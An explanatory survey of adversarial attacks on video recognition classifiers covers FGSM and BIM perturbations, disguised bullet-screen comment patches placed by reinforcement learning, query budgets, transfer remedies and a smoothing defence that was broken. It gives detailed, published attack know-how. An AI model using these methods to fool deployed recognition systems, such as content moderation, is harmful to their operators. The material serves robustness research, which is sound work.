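# Adversarial attacks on video recognition that transfer between models and from images to video

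## How video recognition works and what an attack on it changes

Video recognition is the task of labelling a short video clip with what happens in it, such as "mowing lawn" or "opening presents". The models that do this are neural networks trained on many thousands of labelled clips. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong while a person would still judge it correctly. In video, the alteration can be faint noise over the whole picture, or something viewers clearly notice but don't find suspicious, such as the bullet-screen comments that scroll across the picture on some video sites. Much of the research concerns attackers who want to fool someone else's model without access to its inner workings.

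### From pixels to a label

A computer represents a clip as a four-dimensional array of numbers: T frames, each H pixels high and W pixels wide, with C colour values per pixel. C is normally 3 (red, green and blue), and each value runs from 0 to 255. A common input is 32 frames of 224 × 224 pixels, which contains 32 × 224 × 224 × 3 = 4,816,896 numbers, compared with 150,528 for a single image of the same size. The model maps this array to K scores, one for each possible label. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the model predicts the label with the highest probability.

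Model designs differ mostly in where they combine information across time. The older approach runs an image network on each frame and combines the results afterward. In *Long-term Recurrent Convolutional Networks for Visual Recognition and Description*, Donahue, Hendricks and colleagues (2014) fed the per-frame results in order to an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from one step to the next. Their model (LRCN) predicts a label at every frame of a 16-frame clip and averages the probabilities. Pooling per-frame predictions without an LSTM discards the order of the frames. Carreira and Zisserman (2017) point out in *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?* that such a model cannot tell opening a door from closing one.

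Convolutional networks slide small filters of learned weights over their input. A two-dimensional filter turns a stack of frames into a single image, so the time dimension is lost after one layer. In *Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks*, Tran, Bourdev and colleagues (2014) used 3 × 3 × 3 filters that also slide through time, so the output keeps a time dimension. Their network, C3D, takes 16 frames of 112 × 112 pixels. Of the filter lengths they tested, three frames worked best and one frame worked worst.

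C3D could not reuse the large image networks that already existed. I3D, introduced by Carreira and Zisserman, reuses them by "inflating" an image network. Every N × N filter becomes N × N × N, with the old weights copied N times along the time axis and divided by N. A photograph repeated as a video then produces the same response as the photograph did in the original network. Trained on video frames alone, I3D reached 68.4% accuracy on the Kinetics dataset, compared with 56.1% for a variant of C3D and 53.9% for an image network with an LSTM. Starting from weights trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, raised I3D's accuracy to 71.1%.

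Three later designs turn up again and again as targets in the attack experiments. Non-local networks, from Wang, Girshick and colleagues (2017), in *Non-local Neural Networks*, add blocks to a network such as I3D that connect every position in the clip with every other:

yᵢ = (1/C(x)) · Σⱼ f(xᵢ, xⱼ) · g(xⱼ)

Here i and j are positions in space and time, g(xⱼ) is a learned summary of position j, f measures how strongly the two positions are related, and C(x) rescales the sum. A ball in the first frame can therefore directly affect the response to the same ball in the last frame.

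*SlowFast Networks for Video Recognition* (Feichtenhofer, Fan and colleagues, 2018) introduced SlowFast, which splits the work between two pathways. The slow pathway typically takes one frame in 16 and handles appearance. The fast pathway takes eight times as many frames to capture motion, but it has about an eighth of the channels, so it uses only roughly 20% of the total computation. Side connections feed its results into the slow pathway. The Temporal Pyramid Network (TPN), introduced in *Temporal Pyramid Network for Action Recognition* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2020), is designed for actions that can be quick or slow. Deeper layers of a video network cover longer stretches of time, so TPN combines features from several depths of one network to use both tempos when choosing a label.

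Video transformers don't use convolution. *Is Space-Time Attention All You Need for Video Understanding?* (Bertasius, Wang and Torresani, 2021) introduced TimeSformer, which cuts each frame into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, giving 1,568 patches for eight frames. It then updates each patch with a sum of other patches, weighted by how well they match it. Comparing every patch with every other takes a lot of computation, so the preferred version first compares each patch with those at the same place in other frames, and then with those in its own frame. This reduces the comparisons per patch from 1,569 to 206.

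### The datasets

Most attack papers test on some combination of three video collections. Soomro, Zamir and Shah assembled UCF-101 from user-uploaded videos in *UCF101* (2012). It has 101 action classes and about 27 hours of material, divided into 13,320 clips according to *Review of Action Recognition and Detection Methods* (2016). HMDB-51 is smaller, with 51 classes and 6,766 clips from films and YouTube, according to *Co-segmentation Inspired Attention Module for Video-based Computer Vision Tasks* (2021).

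Kinetics-400 is the large dataset, with 400 classes, about 240,000 training clips and 20,000 validation clips. Each clip lasts around ten seconds and comes from a different YouTube video. In 2026 it was still the most popular benchmark for video recognition, according to *TACO* (2026), a paper on adapting image-and-text models to video. Every class had at least 400 clips at first, but by 2020 the smallest had only 303, according to *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700-2020 Human Action Dataset* (Smaira, Carreira and colleagues, 2020). Two laboratories reporting results on Kinetics-400 may therefore not have exactly the same clips.

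More importantly, recognising the actions in Kinetics-400 depends little on motion. Bertasius and colleagues trained a version of TimeSformer without attention across frames, and it still scored 76.9%, against 78.0% for the preferred version. On Something-Something V2, a dataset whose labels depend on how things move, the same change cut accuracy from 59.5% to 36.6%. Newer and larger models show the same pattern. In a comparison in *V-JEPA 2* (2025), one encoder trained on still images scored 88.5% on Kinetics-400, slightly above the 87.3% of the best V-JEPA 2 video encoder, but on Something-Something V2 it scored 55.4%, against 77.3% for the video encoder. An attack that disrupts individual frames therefore probably disrupts most of what a Kinetics-400 model relies on, so success on that dataset may not generalise to datasets where motion matters more.

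### What the attacker computes

Research on adversarial examples began with still images. Szegedy and colleagues described them in 2013 in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, and a year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published a fast way of making them. Attacks on video recognition appeared at conferences in 2019. Xingxing Wei and colleagues presented an attack that uses full knowledge of the model and changes only a small part of the clip. Linxi Jiang and colleagues presented one that works by sending the model trial inputs.

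The usual formulation, which Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting the Transferability of Video Adversarial Examples via Temporal Translation*, also adopt, is an optimisation problem. Let x be the clip, y its correct label, f the model and δ the perturbation, an array of small changes with the same shape as x. The loss J measures how badly the model does on the correct label; the common choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to y. The attacker looks for

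the δ that maximises J(f(x + δ), y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every value i.

The limit ε, called the perturbation budget, caps the change to each value, but any number of values can change. In many experiments, it is 16, about 6% of the range from 0 to 255.

Solving this exactly is out of reach for a large network, but there is a good shortcut for anyone who can compute the gradient, meaning the slope gᵢ of the loss with respect to each input value. For small changes the loss rises by roughly the sum of gᵢ · δᵢ. Under the limit, that sum is largest when every δᵢ is either +ε or −ε, whichever matches the sign of its slope. The result is the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues:

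x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

The predicted rise is ε times the sum of all the |gᵢ|. That sum has 4.8 million terms, so the total can be large even when each slope is tiny. This helps explain why changes that people barely notice can flip a label.

FGSM trusts the slopes at the starting point over the whole distance ε. The iterated form, the Basic Iterative Method (BIM), takes smaller steps of size α, recomputes the slopes after each one, and clips any value that has strayed more than ε from the original:

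xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(gₖ))

A toy case shows the difference. Take a "clip" of two frames with one grey pixel each, at values 100 and 200, and a model with only two labels. Let m be the score of the correct label minus the score of the wrong one, so that the model is right while m is above zero. Suppose that changing the pixels by a and b gives

m = 5 − a/4 − b/2 + b²/32

At the start m is 5 and the correct label has a probability of 99%. Raising either pixel lowers m, so FGSM with ε = 16 raises both by the full amount, to 116 and 216. But at b = 16 the last two terms cancel out. The margin m falls only to 1, and the model still gives the correct label with a probability of 73%. BIM with steps of 4 goes like this:

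| Step | First pixel | Second pixel | m | Probability of correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 200 | 5 | 99% |
| 1 | 104 | 204 | 2.5 | 92% |
| 2 | 108 | 208 | 1 | 73% |
| 3 | 112 | 208 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 116 | 208 | −1 | 27% |

After the second step, the slope for the second pixel is zero, so its value stays the same while the first pixel's value keeps changing. The model's output is now wrong, and neither pixel's value has changed by more than 16.

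BIM is a stronger attack than FGSM on the model whose gradients it follows, but Wei and colleagues note, citing 2016 work by Kurakin and colleagues, that its perturbations transfer less well to other models. They attribute this to overfitting, which makes the perturbation depend on quirks of one network.

The standard measure of these attacks is the attack success rate, the share of altered videos that the target model misclassifies. Papers usually count only videos that the model classified correctly before the attack. In *Cross-Modal Transferable Adversarial Attacks from Images to Videos*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021) attacked six models whose accuracy on unaltered videos ranged from 75% to 80% on Kinetics-400 and from 81% to 90% on UCF-101. For each class, they used one video that all six models classified correctly. UCF-101 has 101 classes, so each video changes the success rate there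 by about one percentage point, and small differences between methods mean little.

### Kinds of attack

The attacks above are untargeted, so they succeed if the model outputs any wrong label, such as any of the 399 on Kinetics-400. A targeted attack has to produce one label that the attacker picked in advance, so it minimises the loss on that label instead of maximising the loss on the correct one. Targeted attacks are harder, and a success rate for one kind of attack is weak evidence about the other.

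Attacks also differ in how much of the frame they change. The usual perturbation spreads over the whole frame and changes each pixel by at most ε. An adversarial patch covers only a small region, but the attacker can change the pixels there by any amount. People can see a patch, so it has to look like something harmless, and ε doesn't measure how conspicuous it is.

An attacker's options depend mainly on their access to the target model, the one they want to fool. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the target, including its weights, and can compute gradients on it and run BIM directly. This is the easiest case and is mostly useful to developers testing their own systems.

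An attacker who can only submit clips and read the results can use a query attack, which tries out changes and keeps those that lower the score of the correct label. The drawback is the number of queries this takes. *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) compared several such attacks on C3D with UCF-101. An older heuristic method used 14,160 queries on average and succeeded on 30% of the videos, while the more recent AstFocus needed 4,224 for 90%. The paper's own method trains one agent to pick the frames and another to pick the region to disturb. Its most successful variant needed 2,829 queries for 96%, but made larger changes than AstFocus (5.7 against 4.0 on the paper's measure). Thousands of near-identical uploads per video are still a lot to send to a service that bills or monitors its users.

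In a transfer attack, an attacker who cannot query the target computes the perturbation on a surrogate model, which the attacker fully controls, and hopes that it also works on the target. Papers tend to group transfer attacks with query attacks as "black-box", even though a transfer attacker never gets any feedback from the target. The surrogates in published experiments are often very similar to the targets. In the temporal translation experiments of Wei and colleagues, all six video models used the same type of 3D ResNet backbone (ResNet is a widely used family of deep image networks) and were trained on the same datasets. An attacker facing an unknown commercial system could not count on such a similarity.

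An attacker with the least access has no video model, only networks trained on photographs. Attacks from this position are called cross-modal, which in this literature mostly means from still images to video. The image-to-video attack of Wei and colleagues treats a clip as a stack of separate pictures and perturbs each one using an image network. The attacker also has no usable labels, because a label such as "abseiling" describes a whole clip, and the image network was not trained to assign it to a frame.

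### What time adds

An attacker has 32 times as many values to choose in a 32-frame clip as in a single image, so each gradient takes more computation and a search by queries takes much longer. Having many frames also helps the attacker, who can concentrate on the ones that matter most. Ramesh Babu and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing a single frame was enough to fool action recognition models.

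An attack on video can also change the wrong frames, a problem that does not arise with still images. Suppose the slow pathway of a SlowFast network takes one frame in 16 and the fast pathway takes one in two. Of the 15 frames between two that the slow pathway takes, seven go only to the fast pathway and eight go to neither, so changing those eight has no effect. An attacker who does not know which frames the target samples, or where its clip begins, needs a perturbation that works whichever frames are used.

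Video models use motion as well as appearance, but different designs use it differently. Non-local networks relate distant frames directly, SlowFast processes two frame rates in parallel, and TPN combines features from different tempos. A perturbation tuned to how one model uses motion may therefore not affect what another relies on. An attacker who uses an image network to craft the perturbation can't target motion at all. How much this weakens the attack depends on how much the target model relies on motion, and models don't seem to rely on it very much on Kinetics-400.

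## Fooling a classifier with scrolling viewer comments

*Attacking Video Recognition Models with Bullet-Screen Comments* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) showed that a few fake bullet-screen comments can make a video model give the wrong label. The comments are a form of adversarial patch, and the attack relies on viewers not finding a few extra comments odd.

This is a query attack, not a transfer attack. The attacker uses the probabilities returned by the target model to improve the arrangement of the comments. Chen and colleagues did not test whether comments placed to fool one model also fool another.

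### Two earlier attacks on photographs

Jia and Cao (2020) had used a similar disguise on still images in *Adv-watermark*. They pasted semi-transparent logos and lines of text onto photographs, like copyright watermarks. They left the mark itself unchanged and searched only for a position (two coordinates) and a transparency that would make the model wrong. Their search keeps several candidates at once. It makes random jumps from each one, improves the result locally, mixes it with the old candidate, and keeps the mixture if it lowers the correct label's probability. Like the comment attack, it needs the model's probabilities.

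University logos fooled five image models 97% of the time on average when the logo was 4/9 the size of the photograph, and 69% of the time when it was 1/16. Text fooled them 70% to 81% of the time on average, depending on the font size. A logo that covers nearly half of a photograph may work simply by hiding what is in it. But when Jia and Cao allowed marks only on either side of a person's face, the marks still fooled a face recognition model on 50% to 63% of the images.

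The search method comes from *PatchAttack* (Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020), which used reinforcement learning to place patches on photographs. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent makes choices, receives a number called the reward that measures how well they worked, and becomes more likely to repeat choices that led to a high reward. Using plain grey rectangles, the agent reduced the accuracy of ResNet50, an image network, from 73% to zero. The rectangles covered 6.6% of the picture on average and took about 9,700 queries to place. Patches filled with textures typical of particular classes did nearly as well with 3.1% of the picture covered and 983 queries.

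Texture mattered far more in targeted attacks. Plain coloured patches made ResNet50 output the attacker's chosen label for only 26% of the images, compared with 98% to 100% for textured patches. Yang and colleagues explain that a targeted attack has to add information to the picture, while a plain patch only removes it. White comments are much closer to the plain patches and, as one would expect, do badly in targeted attacks.

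Yang and colleagues also found that patches can transfer poorly. They tested patches computed with full knowledge of one network, VGG19, on that network and four others. VGG19's accuracy fell to 0.2%, but the other networks' accuracy, which started between 69% and 76%, fell only to between 56% and 65%. This is weak evidence about comments, because they don't have the finely tuned patterns those patches had.

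### Writing and placing the comments

The attack first uses a captioning model, trained on photographs, to describe the clip's first frame. In the published algorithm, this caption is the text of every comment on the clip. The wording is meant to look natural and vary from clip to clip, but the attack does not optimise it. By contrast, the attacks in *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) use spoken or written words to push a language model toward a chosen wrong answer, which works only if the model understands the words.

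Next, the agent chooses three numbers for each comment: its horizontal position u, its vertical position v, and its transparency α. Chen and colleagues settled on four comments per clip, so the agent, a small LSTM, makes 12 choices in order. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible value, samples one from those probabilities, and uses it as input for the next step. Multiplying the probabilities of the 12 sampled values gives P, the probability of the whole arrangement.

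The program then blends each comment into the picture. For a pixel that the comment covers, with original value x and comment colour p, the new value is

x′ = (p · α + x · (255 − α)) / 255

Although α is called transparency, a higher value makes the comment more opaque. The agent can choose any α from 127 (about half transparent) to 255 (solid). If white text (p = 255) with α = 200 covers a pixel with a value of 100, the new value is (255 × 200 + 100 × 55) / 255 ≈ 222, a change of 122. Even at the lowest α, the pixel would change by 77, nearly five times the budget of 16 common for attacks on the whole frame.

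The program scrolls the comment one pixel to the left in each frame. The models take 16-frame clips, so the comment travels only 15 pixels.

The altered clip goes to the target model, and the agent receives the reward

r = log(1 − q) − λ · IoU

q is the probability that the model gives to the correct label, and IoU measures how much the comments overlap (the area they share, divided by the area they cover together). The first term rises from −4.6 when q is 99% to −0.7 when q is 50% and −0.1 when q is 10%. The weight λ is 0.001, so the overlap penalty is at most 0.001 and barely affects what the agent learns. The comments stay apart mostly because an arrangement with any overlap doesn't count as a success.

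The agent learns with REINFORCE, a standard algorithm from 1992. It tries a batch of 500 arrangements and then adjusts its weights in the direction

(1/500) · Σₙ rₙ · ∇ log Pₙ

where ∇ log Pₙ is the direction that makes arrangement n more likely. Since the rewards are never positive, every arrangement in the batch pushes its own probability down. The ones that left q high push hardest, and because the probabilities must add up to one, the better arrangements gain at their expense.

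This repeats until some arrangement without overlap fools the model or the queries run out. If several arrangements in a batch work, the program picks the one that covers the least of the salient region, the part of the picture where people are most likely to look. The agent starts from scratch for every clip, and each update uses 500 queries.

### Results on three models

Chen and colleagues attacked C3D, LRCN and I3D-Slow, the slow pathway of SlowFast used on its own. They took two test clips per class, 202 from UCF-101 and 102 from HMDB-51, and used only clips that the target model classified correctly before the attack. For comparison, they had an agent of the same kind place a single white square. They also placed comments at random, allowing as many tries as the agent had made queries.

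For learned comments and for the white square, the table gives the success rate, the share of the video covered, and the average number of queries, in that order. The last column gives only the success rate and the share covered.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy before attack | Comments, learned placement | White square, learned placement | Comments, random placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3D, UCF-101 | 85.9% | 90.1%; 7.5%; 4,273 | 73.3%; 16.9%; 7,299 | 68.8%; 9.0% |
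| LRCN, UCF-101 | 64.9% | 99.5%; 5.5%; 1,673 | 97.4%; 14.0%; 1,166 | 97.4%; 8.6% |
| I3D-Slow, UCF-101 | 63.4% | 96.5%; 5.8%; 1,673 | 92.1%; 14.6%; 2,480 | 89.6%; 8.2% |
| C3D, HMDB-51 | 60.0% | 91.2%; 6.4%; 3,122 | 92.2%; 13.5%; 2,500 | 83.3%; 8.8% |
| LRCN, HMDB-51 | 37.4% | 99.0%; 4.8%; 980 | 96.9%; 12.1%; 1,250 | 93.9%; 8.0% |
| I3D-Slow, HMDB-51 | 34.9% | 99.0%; 4.8%; 949 | 100.0%; 11.5%; 760 | 98.0%; 7.8% |

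In every case, the attack fooled the target model on at least 90% of the clips, with comments covering at most 2.5% of the video within the salient region.

The comparison with the white square is less convincing. Chen and colleagues conclude that their attack succeeds more often than PatchAttack and needs fewer queries. It succeeded more often in four of the six cases, but by a large margin only for C3D on UCF-101, and it needed fewer queries in only three cases. The white square is also a weak version of PatchAttack, whose textured patches were much more efficient on photographs. The square was supposed to have the same area as the four comments, but it covered about twice as much of the video or more. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the comments being more scattered, but scattering the comments wouldn't reduce their total area. Perhaps the comments were partly off the screen, or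 the measurement included only the letters.

The query counts probably contain a misprint as well. LRCN and I3D-Slow have the same average on UCF-101, 1,673 queries. For LRCN, this is more than the 1,335 that a simpler search method needed, although Chen and colleagues write that their method reduced the number by over 22%.

A bigger concern is the choice of target models. LRCN and I3D-Slow correctly classified only 63% to 65% of UCF-101 clips and 35% to 37% of HMDB-51 clips. The experiment excludes the clips they originally got wrong, but models with such low accuracy probably get many of the remaining clips right by only a small margin, so a small change can flip the label. The most accurate model in the table, C3D on UCF-101, was also the hardest to fool.

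Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Patch Attacks on Video Recognition*, later ran the comment attack on better models. On Kinetics-400, success fell as model accuracy rose, from 90% of clips against C3D (54% accurate) to 74% against a non-local network (75% accurate) and 65% against TPN (77% accurate). The trend was less consistent on UCF-101, where the attack succeeded on 71% of clips against C3D (86% accurate), 78% against the non-local network (74% accurate) and 82% against TPN (84% accurate). The attack therefore works on more than weak models, though it probably approaches 100% success only on weak ones.

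### How stable the success rate is

To choose their settings, Chen and colleagues ran the attack on C3D with one clip per class from UCF-101. Going from two comments to four raised the success rate from 68% to 79%. Five comments did no better, and six lowered the success rate to 73%, because more comments are more likely to overlap. The success rate also rose with font size at first, peaking at 82% for size 11 and falling to 76% for size 13. They chose size 9, which covers less of the picture. Changing λ from 0.00001 to 0.1 moved the success rate by only four points, as one would expect from such a small penalty.

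The font also affected the results. DejaVu Serif reached 80%, while its condensed version reached 67%, even though the condensed text covered slightly more of the picture. Chen and colleagues don't explain the difference.

With the final settings, the attack in these trials succeeded 80.2% of the time, with an average of 6,718 queries. In the main experiment, which used the same settings, model and dataset, it succeeded 90.1% of the time, with an average of 4,273 queries. The only obvious difference is the sample of clips, 101 in the trials and 202 in the main experiment. The ten-point gap is a little larger than chance would usually produce with samples of this size.

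Other groups' results for the same model and dataset vary even more. Jiang and colleagues measured a success rate of 70.9% with a limit of 10,000 queries. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Efficient Video Adversarial Attack with Stylized Logo on Service Computing*, measured 94%, but they allowed 300,000 queries and increased the batch size and the number of steps. They needed only 2,228 queries on average, so the high limit probably helps mainly with clips that are unusually hard to fool. Overall, the attack fools a C3D model on roughly 70% to 95% of UCF-101 clips.

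Tang and colleagues also adapted the attack to aim for a particular label. Against C3D, this version succeeded on only 8% of UCF-101 clips, after more than 27,000 queries on average. The highest of their four success rates was 25%, for C3D on HMDB-51. An attacker can use comments to get a clip mislabelled, but has little control over the new label.

### What the learned search adds

Random placement already fooled the models on 68.8% to 98.0% of the clips. The agent raised that rate by 21 percentage points for C3D on UCF-101, but by only one to eight points in the other five cases. For I3D-Slow on HMDB-51, the gain was a single clip.

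An ordinary comment may still be unlikely to fool a model, because the random search had as many tries as the agent had used queries and needed only one success. Suppose that only one arrangement in a thousand works for a given clip. In 4,273 independent tries, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.999⁴²⁷³, or about 99%. The high success rate of random placement therefore shows that workable arrangements exist for most clips and aren't extremely rare, which is some evidence that the models' labels are fragile. Chen and colleagues do not report how often a single random arrangement works, which one would need to know to tell whether real comments cause mistakes by accident.

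The agent does find arrangements that cover less of the picture, 4.8% to 7.5% compared with 7.8% to 9.0% for random ones. It also beat basin hopping, a search method that alternates random jumps with local improvement, which had success rates between 65.8% and 97.4%. But the comparison used plain basin hopping, which Jia and Cao had already improved for watermarks. With their smallest conference logos, for example, success rose from 47% to 60%.

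Experiments on photographs point to a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues gave their agent and a random sampling method the same textured patches to place. In targeted attacks on ResNet50, both succeeded nearly 100% of the time, but the agent needed about 8,600 queries and the sampling method about 14,300. Reinforcement learning reduced the number of queries, but the high success rate came mostly from having good patches to place.

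Reinforcement learning may not be the most query-efficient way to design the comments. Jiang and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to choose the number, position and transparency of white comments when the model returned only its top label. Their attack succeeded on 65% of UCF-101 clips against C3D, with an average of 1,229 queries. In the same setting, the original reinforcement learning agent succeeded on 59% with 4,821 queries.

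Attacks work better when they don't have to look like viewer comments. Tang and colleagues tested Sparse-RS, a random search that fills a patch with small coloured squares and keeps the changes that help. It fooled C3D on 98% of UCF-101 clips with an average of 214 queries, a tenth of what the comments took, and covered 5% of the picture. Against I3D it succeeded on 88% of clips, compared with 81% for comments.

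### Attackers who see only the label

The reward depends on the probability of the correct label, so the original attack needs a service that returns probabilities. Many services might return only the top label. Every failed arrangement would then get the same reward, apart from the tiny overlap penalty, and the attack normally ends at the first success. The agent would have almost nothing to learn from, so its search would be close to random.

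Jiang and colleagues found that hiding the probabilities lowered the attack's success rate on UCF-101 from 71% to 59% for C3D, from 78% to 68% for the non-local network and from 82% to 65% for TPN. On Kinetics-400, the rate fell by 9 points for C3D and 13 points for the non-local network, but rose slightly for TPN. Even with the probabilities hidden, the attack worked on more than half of the clips.

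It offers no protection against the attack that Jiang and colleagues designed for this setting, which pastes rectangles from a different video into some of the frames. The attack starts with rectangles that already fool the model and shrinks them while the model stays wrong, so it never needs to know how close a failed attempt came. It fooled all three models on every clip, with rectangles that covered between 0.7% and 6.1% of the video. The small final area is more impressive than the 100% success rate, which is partly a result of the design, since rectangles from another video will fool a model if they are large enough. The attack can also make a model predict a chosen label, but the rectangles then have to cover between 7% and 26% of the video.

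### Whether viewers would notice

Chen and colleagues claim that the comments arouse no suspicion because such comments are common, but they did not ask any viewers. They show one example in which a saliency model, which predicts where people look at first glance, highlights the white square but not the comments. This is reasonable evidence that comments stand out less than a white square, but it is a weak comparison because people would notice a white square in a video immediately.

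How easily viewers could spot the fake comments depends partly on the site. Tang and colleagues point out that many video sites let viewers switch comments off, and the fake ones would stay on the screen because they are part of the picture. Viewers could well find it strange if all the comments on a clip have the same text, as in the published algorithm. The text is also a literal description of the scene, which isn't how people usually comment on videos.

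The comments change the video quite a lot by numerical measures of image quality. Jiang and colleagues compared them with their own rectangles on a similarity scale where 1 means two pictures are identical, and the comments scored 0.86 while the rectangles scored 0.98. But such measures are a poor guide to how suspicious a viewer would be, because a small piece of an unrelated video changes fewer pixels than four comments do and yet is much harder to explain.

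### Smoothing out the patches

Chen and colleagues also tested their attack against *Local Gradients Smoothing* (Naseer, Khan and Porikli, 2018), a defence based on the observation that patches of adversarial noise contain many abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The method measures how sharply the picture changes at each pixel and scales the result to a value g between 0 and 1. It then divides the picture into overlapping blocks of 15 × 15 pixels. In blocks where the average g is above 0.1, it multiplies each pixel by 1 − λg, or by zero if that is negative. Here λ is the smoothing strength and is unrelated to the overlap penalty. At λ = 2.3, the strongest setting that Naseer and colleagues report, any pixel in those blocks with g above about 0.43 turns black.

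On photographs, smoothing worked well against noise patches designed without it in mind. A patch covering 2% of the image cut the accuracy of an Inception v3 network from 75.6% to 11.0%, and smoothing brought it back to 70.9%. Smoothing also lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 75.6% to 71.1%.

With smoothing applied to every frame, the comments still fooled the models more often than the white square did, on 68% to 94% of the clips compared with 54% to 76%. Smoothing lowered the comments' success rate by 5 to 22 percentage points.

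These numbers are hard to interpret because Chen and colleagues don't say whether the agent searched against the smoothed model or whether they smoothed the finished videos afterward. Searching against the smoothed model would be a much tougher test of the defence, because the agent could learn to get around it. They also don't report how often the models misclassify unaltered clips after smoothing, so some of the "successes" may be errors caused by the smoothing itself. Jiang and colleagues noticed that smoothing damages clean videos to some extent, and in several of their tests smoothing made the attack easier.

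The defence was also weaker than the comparison suggests. Chen and colleagues chose it because it had shown the best accuracy of the patch defences studied so far, citing *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020). But Chiang and colleagues had broken it by including the smoothing step in the gradient calculation, which cut accuracy under attack from 78% to 14% for patches of 42 × 42 pixels and from 71% to 3% for patches of 60 × 60. Those attackers had full knowledge of the model, but textured patches placed by queries alone also got past the smoothing. In Yang and colleagues' targeted attack on ResNet50, smoothing lowered the success rate only from 99.7% to 97.5%, although the patches had to cover 13% of the picture instead of 10%.

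Retraining a model on altered pictures is an imperfect defence. Jia and Cao retrained an image network on photographs with one university's logo added, but that logo still fooled it about half the time, and red text fooled it more than 90% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that the natural defence against comments is software that detects and removes text.

### Searching for frames and regions instead

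Later work has used reinforcement learning to choose where in a clip to add ordinary distortion, without disguising it as a comment or logo. For example, Ramesh Babu and colleagues at Hewlett Packard Labs published a robustness test in June 2025 that does this. It also relies on the model's confidence, but it aims to measure how easily a model fails when distortion is kept to a minimum.

The agent that picks the frames gets a higher reward for choosing a small number that represent the clip well. The agent that picks the region lays a coarse grid over each chosen frame, picks a cell, and then picks a smaller cell inside it. It gets a higher reward for cells that contain objects and movement. Both agents also get a reward when the model's confidence drops. The program then blurs the chosen cells, adds random noise to them or replaces pixels with dead ones, always at a fixed strength. Once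 the label is wrong, the program removes every unnecessary distortion.

Across four video models and two datasets, the three kinds of distortion succeeded on 78% to 100% of the clips. The most striking result was for SlowFast on HMDB-51, where dead pixels worked on 99% of the clips with 203 queries on average. AstFocus, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, needed 2,295 queries for 96%. AstFocus did better on the TSM model, where it succeeded on every HMDB-51 clip, compared with 90% for the best of the three distortions.

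Shrinking the cells from 13 × 13 pixels to 5 × 5 reduced the average change to SlowFast's HMDB-51 clips from 1.48 to 0.22 but raised the number of queries from 555 to 2,361. Using both agents took 110 queries, compared with 136 for the region agent alone and 149 for the frame agent alone.

Ramesh Babu and colleagues' comparison with earlier methods has some flaws. They set a limit of 10,000 queries but list averages of up to 14,160 for one older method, so those figures must come from runs with a different limit. The average changes for TSM and C3D on HMDB-51 are also identical for all three distortions (0.835, 1.824 and 1.016), which looks like a copying error. The newer method's query counts are averages over test videos, so they seem to leave out the queries used to train its agents beforehand. The comment attack trains a new agent for every clip and includes that training in its counts.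 An attacker with only a few videos to disguise would also need queries for the newer method's training, and so might not save any by using it.

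## Transferring an attack from one video model to another

The comment attack has to query the target model hundreds or thousands of times, while a transfer attack doesn't query it at all. But the target has different weights from the surrogate and often a different design, so a perturbation that always fools the surrogate may have very little effect on the target.

### Why perturbations transfer and why they often fail

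Write g for the surrogate's gradient and h for the target's. FGSM follows the signs of g, so the target's loss rises by roughly

ε · Σᵢ hᵢ · sign(gᵢ)

Each value where the two slopes have the same sign adds to the sum, and each value where they have opposite signs subtracts from it. Suppose all the slopes are equally steep and the signs agree for 60% of the values. The loss then rises by 60% − 40% = 20% of the rise a white-box attack on the target would achieve. If the two gradients were unrelated, the signs would agree about half the time and the terms would cancel out. Networks that learn the same task from the same data probably agree more often than that, and over millions of values even a small excess can change the label.

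BIM's perturbations transfer less well than FGSM's because they overfit to the surrogate, much as a model can overfit to its training data. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared the two attacks on 1,000 photographs, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ε = 16 and ten steps for BIM. BIM fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of the photographs but seven other ordinary networks on an average of only 20%. FGSM, which takes a single step, fooled ResNet-50 on 49% and the other seven on an average of 29%.

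### Remedies from image research

Most remedies stop the perturbation from following the surrogate's gradient too closely. Momentum keeps a running total M of past gradients and takes the sign of that total instead of the sign of the latest gradient:

Mₖ₊₁ = μ · Mₖ + gₖ / Σ|gₖ|

Here μ sets how slowly old gradients fade, and dividing each new gradient by the sum of its components' absolute values gives every step a similar weight. Components that keep the same sign build up over the steps, because those that keep changing sign largely cancel out.

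Three other methods alter the picture before computing the gradient. One randomly resizes it and pads the edges at each step. Another averages the gradients over copies shifted by a few pixels, which in practice amounts to blurring the gradient. The third averages them over copies with all pixel values scaled down. A fifth remedy, the skip gradient method, changes how the gradient passes back through the surrogate. In a ResNet, each block adds a correction to its input, so the gradient can return through the correction or through the "skip connection" that bypasses it. The method gives more weight to the skip connection.

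Wang and colleagues retested all five in the same setting. The last four rows use momentum as well.

| Attack on photographs | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | ViT (a transformer) | Average of seven other networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% | 28.5% |
| BIM, ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| Momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 34.3% |
| Random resizing | 98.7% | 71.0% | 27.5% | 50.9% |
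| Spatial shifts | 97.8% | 57.9% | 15.3% | 31.1% |
| Scaling | 100.0% | 70.2% | 24.5% | 48.5% |
| Skip gradients | 100.0% | 73.2% | 18.9% | 47.2% |

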